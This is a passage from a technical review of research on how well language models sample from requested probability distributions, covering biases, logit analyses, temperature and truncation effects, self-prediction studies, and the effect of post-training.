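The three models fail in different ways. Only Gemma 4 always chooses the likelier letter. It did so in all 23,040 replies to prompts that gave the letters unequal probabilities, across every temperature Foster tried. Qwen3.8 comes within three percentage points of the target at four of the nine values, but it chooses a letter 18 percent of the time when the target is 1 percent. Nemotron favors whichever letter is named in the prompt, even when the target for that letter is 1 percent.

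Yang and Zhang looked at the same relationship on a finer scale. They asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, made 100 independent calls for each p, and plotted the share of "1" answers against p. A perfect sampler's curve would follow the diagonal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve was a step, close to 0 for p below one half and close to 1 above it. At p = 0.45, it answered "1" in two of 100 calls. The seven other models they tested also had step-shaped curves.

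A model with a perfect step curve always picks the more likely option, so its total variation distance (TV) from the target is the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is 0.49 for a 51/49 target but only 0.01 for a 99/1 target, so the model looks almost perfect on lopsided targets even though it never randomizes. Its TV averages 0.25 over evenly spaced values of p from 0 to 1. An average TV therefore depends heavily on which targets the tester chose.

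The pattern is less consistent with three options. When Yang and Zhang asked for "0" half the time, "1" 40 percent of the time and "2" 10 percent of the time, the share of "0" ranged from 0 to 100 percent across five models. Some models therefore settled on an option other than "0", even though it was meant to be the most likely.

### Results on other models

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Their 15 distributions ranged from a 70/30 coin to the Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. They made 1,000 independent requests per distribution and counted a p-value above 0.01 as a pass. Ten models passed none of the tests, and the eleventh passed only the coin.

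With that many calls, a model that was about four percentage points off would fail the coin test, so the pass rate alone does not show how bad the samples were. Zhao and colleagues also report the distances from the target probability. On the coin, eight of the 11 models missed by 27 points or more, and a model that always gave the likelier side would miss by about 30.

Gu and colleagues found equally clear failures in two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro when they tested each on random digits, a uniform interval and a normal distribution. The largest of the 12 p-values was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the normal distribution.

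Models do differ in how far they miss. Jang and colleagues repeated their plain sampling prompt on five more models, and on the same five targets the average TV was:

- 0.29 for GPT-5.4
- 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash
- 0.39 for DeepSeek V3.2
- 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Llama 3.3 70B

GPT-4o's average total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.52. GPT-5.4 came fairly close on a 70/30 choice, giving its usual answer 77 percent of the time in one run, but its TV was 0.50 on a target with two peaks. When asked for a list of 20 example draws, all five models stayed within 0.05 of every target.

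The newest models in these experiments are Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Foster tested only with reasoning on. In 2,880 replies where the letters had unequal probabilities, these models chose the less likely letter 6 times, while accurate sampling would give about 500. Haiku and Flash are Anthropic's and Google's smaller, faster models, so it is uncertain whether the two companies' largest current models do better.

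### Favorite numbers and positions

Models also favor certain answers when the prompt asks only for something random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. Its 200 answers included only 15 different numbers, whereas a perfect sampler would produce about 87. When 42 was forbidden, it answered 37 about half the time. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls.

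The most common answer varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89 percent. GPT-5.4 spread its answers over 59 numbers and gave its most common answer, 73, only 11 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues suggest that models often pick numbers like 7 and 42 because they are common in the training data.

That explanation does not cover preferences for certain positions in a list. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the favorite was "up". After they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the favorites became "left" and "right", which were now in the middle.

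Position bias can make multiple-choice tests written by models easier to guess. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical questions each, with instructions to place the correct answer uniformly at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put it at C in 54.6 percent of questions and at A in 4.5 percent, so a student who always guessed C would get more than half of the questions right. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 percent and at D in 5.5 percent.

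In some models, these preferences matter only when the target probabilities are equal. Yang and Zhang gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon", and asked for a 50/50 choice. The model strongly preferred some words, especially when they were listed first. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the target for the first-listed word to 49 percent, the model never chose that word in any pair.

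Nemotron's preferences are more persistent. At a stated probability of 1 percent, it chose the named letter in 38 percent of Foster's prompts that listed that letter first and in 74 percent of those that listed it second. Shuffling the options would average out the effect of order but would not remove Nemotron's bias toward the named letter.

### The error is in the probabilities, not the draw

A wrong frequency could come from a misread instruction, wrong probabilities, or a faulty draw. The swapped letters and the forbidden numbers are evidence against GPT-4o having misread the instruction. Ruling out a faulty draw requires looking at the probabilities before sampling.

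Arabi and colleagues computed the exact outcome distributions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In their starkest example, a coin should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, but the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Sampling from that distribution with a perfect random-number generator would still produce heads about two-thirds of the time.

Jang and colleagues read GPT-4o's logits with and without the instruction stating the target probabilities. For a choice between A and B with no stated probabilities, the two logits differed by 6.5. Adding the 70/30 instruction should have reduced this gap to about 0.85, but it rose to 14.75. For the target with five unequal options, the top two logits were equal without the instruction and more than 16 apart with it. The stated probabilities changed GPT-4o's logits in the way that evidence about which single answer is correct would.

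Gu and colleagues found similarly lopsided probabilities in a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off. When they asked OLMo3-7B-Think for a uniformly random digit, it gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. Its base model, which had no post-training, was much closer to uniform.

### What temperature can repair

GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to give the 70/30 split. Jang and colleagues calculate that it would need a temperature of at least 56 for its five unequal options, where the top two should have odds of 4 to 3. So even without OpenAI's upper limit, no single temperature would work for both targets.

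A temperature of 17 would also garble the rest of the reply, because it flattens the probabilities of all other tokens. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 30 below that of the preferred letter. At temperature 1 they would almost never appear, but at 17 only about one reply in 12,000 would begin with A or B. Software could restrict the draw to those two letters, but an operator who knew both the logit gap and the target could simply make the draw directly.

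With more than two options, one temperature has to correct several probabilities at once. If the model gives option i the probability p_i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p_i^(1/T). This matches the target q only if p_i is proportional to q_i^T for every option. So the model must already rank the options correctly, and it must exaggerate or understate all the differences in log probability between them by the same factor.

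The coin with a 0.678 probability of heads fails the ranking condition. Raising the temperature to 2 brings heads down to about 0.59, but no temperature brings it below one half. The target is 0.005, so the error is always at least 0.495.

Arabi and colleagues also measured the most that adjusting the temperature could help, across 100 targets from five families of distributions. They chose the best temperature for each target using knowledge of the target that an ordinary user would not have. This "oracle" setting lowered the median excess TV by only 19 percent, from 0.589 to 0.478. Restricting the draws to valid outcomes gave a median of 0.600.

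Sweeps on larger models show the same limits:

- Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature of 2, and its response curve remained a step.
- In Foster's task, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. At 2, a fifth of its replies were invalid.
- Jang and colleagues varied GPT-4o's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 on 13 of the survey questions, and the average TV moved only from 0.49 to 0.46.
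- Gu and colleagues went as high as 10 with Qwen3, where the samples still failed the tests and the model often broke the required answer format. They left top-p and top-k at their recommended values during this sweep, so it doesn't isolate temperature as cleanly as Foster's does.

Raising the temperature does help some models. The average error of Foster's Qwen3.8 fell from 17.6 percentage points at temperature 0.25 to 9.1 points at temperature 1. At 1.25 the error rose slightly, to 9.5 points, even though the overall share of less likely letters was 19.8 percent, close to the correct 17.3 percent. A model can therefore choose less likely letters about as often as it should overall, but too often in some cases and too rarely in others.

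Meister and colleagues report the largest improvement. Rescaling GPT-4's answer probabilities with a temperature cut their average total variation distance from the human answers from 0.55 to 0.27. GPT-3.5 improved from 0.46 to 0.30, but Llama 3 70B only from 0.50 to 0.47. GPT-4's logits probably ranked many of the survey answers correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. Temperature scaling is therefore worth trying when a model's logits are available, provided that someone tests the result against known targets.

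### What truncation does to rare actions

If top-p or top-k removes a total probability m, the total variation distance between the original distribution and the truncated one is m. Top-p can remove at most 1 − p, so a setting of 0.95 changes the distribution over a one-token choice by at most 0.05.

Truncation can cause a serious failure even when the total variation distance is small, because the removed actions now have probability zero. Suppose an agent should audit 3 percent of tax returns, and the model's probabilities are exactly right. With top-p at 0.95, "don't audit" meets the threshold by itself because its probability is 0.97, so the agent never audits anyone. The total variation distance is only 0.03, but the agent's policy no longer deters tax evasion.

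Top-k has no such bound. If an agent is meant to choose uniformly among 200 names that each begin with a different token, a top-k of 20 removes 90 percent of the probability, and 180 of the names can never come up. An operator who wants rare actions to occur should therefore turn off both kinds of truncation.

Turning off sampling filters such as top-p only preserves the model's existing probabilities. On Jang and colleagues' survey questions, GPT-4o's average total variation distance (TV) stayed between 0.48 and 0.49 for every top-p from 0.5 to 1.

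### When the description is wrong too

Not every model describes distributions well. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to name the target distribution's family and parameters, such as a binomial with a given number of trials, and for five of six families it was right on at least 90 percent of targets. But when they asked it to list possible outcomes with their probabilities, the lists had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target. They conclude that the model's written probabilities were as wrong as its draws.

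This result and GPT-4o's near-perfect descriptions come from rather different tests. Jang and colleagues used at most five options with round probabilities. Arabi and colleagues used targets that often have many more outcomes, with probabilities that come from formulas. A model can sometimes name the family just by repeating a phrase from the prompt, but to write the list it must either compute each probability or copy a long series of numbers without mistakes.

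Model size may matter as well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters as the Qwen model, wrote lists within 0.10 of all five of Jang and colleagues' targets. The two experiments used different models and different targets, so they cannot show which difference matters more.

When an agent writes down probabilities and leaves the draw to a random-number tool, the practical risk is that the written probabilities are wrong. The tool will sample from whatever list the model wrote, even one with a TV of 0.71. Before relying on this method, a developer should check the written probabilities on targets as complicated as the ones the agent will face.

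## Whether models can predict their own choice frequencies

A model can describe a target distribution correctly and still be wrong about its own choices. GPT-4o, for instance, could describe the 70/30 split that Jang and colleagues gave it, but it always chose A. If someone had asked it how many of 100 separate calls would end in A, the right answer would have been about 100. An answer of 70, although it matched the target, would have been about 30 too low.

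Self-prediction differs from describing the target, and both differ from steering, which means producing the requested frequencies. To test self-prediction, a tester shows the model a prompt and asks what share of calls with that prompt would end in A. The tester then sends the prompt alone many times, each in a fresh conversation, and compares the actual share of A with the prediction. A test of steering compares the same share with the target.

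The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to measure what models know about themselves, has tasks for both abilities. In its output-control task, a model must pick two words and give them set probabilities of being its next token, such as 70 percent for one and 30 percent for the other. Foster's stated-strategy task is a newer test of the same kind, and no model reliably met its targets without a randomization tool.

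The dataset's self-prediction results were better, but uneven. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recounts that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But when two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, all the models were only marginally above chance at predicting which rule they would use. That task is closer to a random choice, because the prompt doesn't determine the answer.

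### Comparing a model with an outside observer

A model may predict its own choices correctly without using any information about itself. For example, GPT-4o usually answers 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and anyone who knows that people favor 7 could guess that. Numbers from 1 to 100 make a better test because models' favorites differ. GPT-4o answers 42 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 47, so Claude would be wrong if it predicted 42 only because that number is famous.

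Reports about sampling temperature have the same weakness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed able to identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but its reports followed the wording of the request. When asked for a "factual" sentence, it generally reported a low temperature.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out such shortcuts in *Looking Inward* by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Their questions began "Suppose you were asked the following", quoted a prompt, and asked for one property of the response, such as its second character or whether it was an even number. The model had to answer without a reasoning trace. The researchers then ran the quoted prompt in a separate conversation at temperature 0 to find the true answer.

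Before any further training, the models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. If self-prediction relied only on those examples, the other models should have done equally well.

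Each model predicted its own responses more accurately than the other model did. On datasets left out of the training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4 percent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama barely rose after 10,000 examples.

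Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no questions about hypothetical behavior. Where the model's responses changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent.

These accuracies concern only the most likely response. To study frequencies, Binder and colleagues sampled predictions and actual responses 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second letter is then "a" in 70 percent of responses, so a well-calibrated model should predict "a" 70 percent of the time. On lists of animals, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while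 training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3. The improvement from self-prediction training is surprising because the training examples contained only temperature-0 responses, which don't show how likely the alternatives were.

But the model in this test predicts one letter per call and never states a frequency. Its predictions match its responses only in aggregate, so an agent that needs to know its own frequency within a single call can't learn it from one predicted letter.

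Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked about the second letter of its response might first compute the response in its intermediate layers and then extract the letter. This would explain why training failed for properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review or the name of a story's main character. If they are right, a model may be able to predict a choice it makes in one token, but probably not a choice that depends on a long reasoning trace it hasn't written yet.

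### The dispute over privileged access

Binder and colleagues interpret the advantage of self-prediction as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that there may be a simpler explanation. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers may fit its own behavior best even without introspection. The fair comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

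Song and colleagues made this comparison with 21 open models and no fine-tuning. In one experiment, they computed the probabilities each model gave to two possible next words, then asked the model in a separate prompt which word was the better continuation. Once they controlled for how similar the models were, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. In a second experiment, on grammar, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Asking which word is better differs slightly from asking which word the model would produce, so this result is stronger evidence about linguistic judgments than about choice frequencies.

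Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. They had models reason about 196 ethical dilemmas with two options and then give a probability for each option, and averaged these probabilities over ten runs. In separate calls, the models predicted those probabilities without reasoning. Across this task and three others, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2 also came much closer to the probabilities it gave after reasoning when it was asked to predict them than when it was asked to answer the dilemmas without reasoning.

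These models, though, predicted a written distribution. A model could correctly predict that it would write "70/30" after reasoning and still choose A every time. The experiment shows that models have some ability to predict their own descriptions, but not whether they can predict their choices.

Other recent comparisons mostly suggest that models lack privileged access to their own behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own behavior and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama better than Llama did, although in another pairing the models were better at predicting themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examines,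 a simple linear classifier matches the models' own performance using only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

An agent that wants to correct its choices can do without privileged access, however. It needs an accurate prediction, wherever that comes from.

### Predicting a frequency in one call

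One task in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark is nearly the test described at the start of this section. The model receives a prompt and a feature, such as a keyword, and outputs the probability that its response would contain the feature. The researchers then count how often the feature appears in independent responses.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its code for a small Python problem would call at least one function from a given list, but only one of five samples did. If 0.92 had been correct, a result that low would occur about once in 5,000 experiments. Five samples are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 0.7, but they are enough to show that the prediction was wrong. Zeng and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it isn't evidence about the typical error.

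They also correct for how easy a model is to predict, using a skill score that subtracts the score of a dummy predictor. For frequencies, the dummy always gives the model's average rate over the test prompts. Current models had some skill, though far below the maximum. Reinforcement learning improved the aggregate score in three families of open models.

Tests of mixed strategies need a similar correction. The rule of predicting 100 percent for whichever letter is more likely perfectly predicts Gemma 4's choices on Foster's unequal targets, and anyone could apply it after seeing a few of the model's answers.

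Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict broader rates in their own behavior, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back. Across 12 models and nine evaluations, predictions based on a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with measured rates. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models to predict the behavior of "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the predictions seem to reflect a general picture of AI assistants. Using the average measured behavior of other models as the prediction gave 0.53.

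Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest, and label as interpretation, that this is because the computation that produces a response also contains information about that response, while no single computation contains a rate across many situations.

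A choice frequency on one prompt falls between these cases. If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning trace, one computation contains the frequency, and training might teach the model to report it. Blandfort and Pawar's poor results for rates across different questions therefore don't settle whether a model could learn to report the probability of a one-letter choice.

### When predicting changes the choice

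The experiments above keep the prediction and the behavior in separate conversations. But when an agent predicts its own frequencies in its reasoning trace, the question and the prediction become part of the text that determines its choice. Blandfort and Pawar list "asking does not influence behaving" among the assumptions of their method, and they note that, as survey researchers know, asking people about their behavior can influence it.

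Small additions to a prompt can have large effects that models fail to predict. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school math problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly. GPT-5.5 then answered wrongly in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten, though both models predicted that their answer would stay the same. A choice frequency measured on a prompt without a prediction may therefore be wrong for the same prompt with a prediction added.

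Let g(r) be the probability that a model chooses A after writing that it will choose A with probability r. The prediction is correct only if

$$g(r) = r$$

Suppose the model treats its prediction like a stated target and always picks the option it rated more likely. Then g(r) is 0 for r below one half and 1 for r above it. Predicting A 70 percent of the time makes A certain, so the only correct predictions are 0, 1 and possibly one half. If the model instead compensates by always picking the option it rated less likely, g(r) is 1 for r below one half and 0 for r above it. Any prediction other than one half is then wrong, and one half is correct only if the model splits evenly after predicting it.

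Training a model to predict itself creates a slower version of this problem. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behavior, the training also changed that behavior. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

Asking a model about a choice after it has chosen avoids the feedback, because a later question can't alter a probability the model has already computed. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to answer questions about their internal states at an earlier token, including what probability they gave to the token that came next, and the logits provide the correct answer. Geiping reports that models can learn to report several of these properties, including how spread out the next-token distribution was, without losing other capabilities. He argues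 for checking the reports against the model's current state throughout training, since older labels would describe an earlier version of the model.

For a one-letter answer, an accurate report of this kind would give the choice frequency directly. After a reasoning trace, it would reflect only that trace, which is also a limitation of the logits.

### What an accurate prediction could correct

A developer can usually learn a model's choice frequencies by counting its choices, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge about their own tasks. Self-prediction would be useful to an agent that faces a new prompt and has no record of earlier calls and no chance to make test calls.

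A model that could predict its own choice frequencies could correct a known bias, provided that its choices respond gradually to the stated probability. In Foster's tests, Qwen3.8, answering without reasoning, chose the named letter 31 percent of the time when the stated probability was 33.3 percent, and 66 percent of the time when it was 50 percent. If the response is roughly linear in between, stating about 42 percent should produce an even split. A model that could predict this curve could work out the adjusted target itself. This correction fails for Gemma 4, whose choices switch abruptly from one letter to the other when the stated probability is around 50 percent, so none of the stated probabilities Foster tried made it choose a letter anywhere near 30 percent of the time.

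An operator who can adjust logits has a more direct correction. If a model chooses A with probability p and the target is q, the necessary change to A's logit at temperature 1 is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Moving from 80 to 70 percent takes a change of −0.54 in log-odds. The operator has to make this change in software, because the model does not apply it by writing the number in its trace.

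When one action has probability near 1, even a perfect prediction gives the model no way to randomize. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will always choose A, and the target is 70/30. It should switch to B in 30 percent of calls, but choosing which calls to switch requires the same 70/30 draw that it can't make. This may be why Jang and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's average TV only from 0.52 to 0.47 when they told it how often it had given each answer.

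Procedures that combine several biased draws can remove a bias, but they need some variation to work with. The entropy of a two-way choice, in bits, measures that variation:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the model's independent one-letter answers are the only source of randomness, one exact draw from a target distribution q takes at least H(q)/H(p) answers on average, where H is entropy and p is the distribution of the model's answers. For a 70/30 target, the minimum is about 1.2 answers when the model chooses A with probability 0.80 and 11 when it chooses A with probability 0.99. The minimum rises to about 49,000 when the logit gap between the two letters is 14, which is similar to GPT-4o's.

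## Base models compared with instruction-tuned models

Logit gaps as large as GPT-4o's seem to come mostly from post-training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, usually spread their probability more evenly when a prompt asks for a random choice. They still miss many target probabilities, because a model can predict text well without being able to follow a request for particular probabilities.

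### Two senses of calibration

Researchers usually call a model calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives its preferred answers a probability of 70 percent on a set of questions, 70 percent of those answers should be correct. An agent with a mixed strategy needs its choice probabilities to match the distribution it is supposed to follow, and a model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

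Text prediction rewards the first kind. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave that token. If "yes" follows a certain context with frequency p and "no" follows it otherwise, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at q = p. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is 70 percent confident on some questions but right on only 60 percent. If there are two possible answers, lowering its confidence to 60 percent would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, and training should find such an easy improvement.

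The early evidence concerned single tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report among the evidence that base models are usually calibrated on the next token. They also cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where the answer is a single token.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the idea to longer answers. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across four model families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned before answering were not.

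A model calibrated in this way matches the frequencies in its training text, whatever the prompt requests. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) cites psychology papers from the 1970s for the finding that people asked for a random number pick 7 too often. Suppose 7 follows 20 percent of such requests in the training text. The loss is then smallest when the model gives 7 a probability of 20 percent, reproducing the human bias even if the request was for a uniform choice.

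Stories about real dice may cause the same problem, since writers invent most of the rolls. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) had the early base model GPT-2 complete a sentence about the result of rolling a 20-sided die. Its probabilities were far from uniform.

Calibration is also an average over many questions. A model could be 70 percent confident on two kinds of question, get 50 percent of one kind and 90 percent of the other right, and still count as calibrated. A mixed strategy, by contrast, needs the right probabilities for the specific prompt the agent is facing.

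### Random numbers before and after post-training

West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. Llama-Instruct is Meta's own. The other three come from Tulu 3, an open recipe with three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers and produces Tulu-SFT.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers and produces Tulu-DPO.
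- Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on rewards and produces Tulu-Full.

Each model generated 1,500 valid integers from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were not uniform, and 7 was their most common answer too. But the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform on a chi-square measure. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, while Tulu-SFT was the closest to uniform of the tuned models. Every 70B model was farther from uniform than its 8B counterpart.

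West and Potts tested whether the base models have an advantage only because their probabilities are flatter overall. They raised the temperature of the tuned 8B models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models were still farther from uniform than the base model, and the higher temperature moved more of their probability onto invalid answers.

Gu and colleagues found a similar difference when they measured the logits for a random digit with reasoning turned off. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each of the ten digits a probability between 5.0 and 13.5 percent, a total variation (TV) distance of 0.12 from uniform. The post-trained version put 97 percent on two digits, which raised the TV to 0.77. For OLMo 3 7B, the TV rose from 0.11 in the base version to 0.65 in the post-trained version.

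Neither of these base models favored 7, which got 10.5 and 11.7 percent, less than several other digits. Human favorites therefore explain only some of base models' errors.

### Games against an opponent who sees the probabilities

West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could read their next-token probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched the one the model was most likely to pick. The model lost a round only when it made its most likely choice, so its loss rate measures how predictable it was. The table shows the percentage of rounds lost.

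| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Base | 47.9 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Tulu-SFT | 51.4 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| Tulu-DPO | 58.1 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| Tulu-Full | 61.4 | 55.9 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | 57.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 69.0 |

The base models were much harder to find in hide-and-seek than the instruction-tuned models. The difference in rock-paper-scissors was smaller, and the 70B Tulu-SFT lost slightly fewer rounds than its base model. But the base model did better overall, winning 34 percent of rounds compared with 26 percent for Tulu-SFT. Within the Tulu recipe, the DPO and RL stages each raised the loss rate in all four columns, though the RL stage's increase in the 70B rock-paper-scissors games was small enough to be chance.

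In rock-paper-scissors, the base models usually gave their most likely move a probability near one half. The tuned models were sometimes more predictable than the base models ever were, and the 70B Llama-Instruct was almost deterministic in some rounds. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models did not show this pattern consistently.

### Locating the change in post-training

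Jang and colleagues tested how well three pairs of base and tuned models sample from stated probabilities. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and two unequal distributions over five options. They made 200 independent calls to each model for each target.

| Model family | Average TV, base | Average TV, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
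| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also sampled poorly. All three had a TV of at least 0.30 on both unequal five-option targets. One clear exception to the general pattern was the 70/30 choice, where the tuned Llama had a TV of only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model. But it was off by 41 percentage points on a fair coin, so its success at 70/30 may have been luck.

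According to public descriptions, Mistral's tuned model had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so sampling can get worse without reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2, an open family whose developers released a checkpoint from every training stage, the error grew at each stage. Average TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A second run gave the same order.

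Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so these numbers do not measure how much damage each method would do by itself. The last stage may have added little damage because the probabilities were already so concentrated.

Additional training does not always make sampling worse. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and was trained on trillions more tokens, but not on instructions. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the tuned model's 0.540.

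Prompts could account for some of the difference between base and tuned models. Base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction, so Jang and colleagues showed them three solved examples first, while the tuned models received only the request, in their usual chat format. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt, the researchers took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

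$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

All of these models received the same prompt with three examples. The average TV was:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

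At α = 1, the weights are those of the tuned model. The tuned Qwen's TV was 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 with the chat format, so the prompt accounts for a little under a quarter of the original gap and the weights account for the rest. For OLMo-2 after SFT, changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Post-training made Llama slightly better at describing the target distributions but considerably worse at sampling from them. When Jang and colleagues asked for lists of 20 example draws, the base model's lists had an average TV of 0.08 and the tuned model's 0.06.

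### What the training examples contribute

The training stage that narrows a model's output most can depend on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied several versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

The "Think" version was trained on the reasoning traces of two other models. It lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during SFT and another 4 percentage points during DPO. The "Instruct" version was trained on more varied sources. Its SFT started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some diversity, reducing the loss to 38 percent. DPO then removed another 23 percentage points. Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93 percent of its diversity on average.

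A loss of diversity is not always an error, since a base model's replies may vary partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct replies only. About 83 percent of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38 percent remained on a set of programming problems.

SFT uses the same loss as text prediction, so in principle it pulls a model toward the distribution of its examples, whether that is narrow or broad. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws are the same:

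$$C(q) = \sum_i q_i^2$$

A 70/30 choice has a collision probability of 0.58, and a fixed choice has 1. Random errors in training raise the collision probability on average, even if they cancel out in the choice probabilities. For example, if one training run produces 80/20 and another 60/40, the choice probabilities average 70/30, but the collision probabilities average 0.60. Systematic errors can raise or lower it, depending on where the model starts relative to the target.

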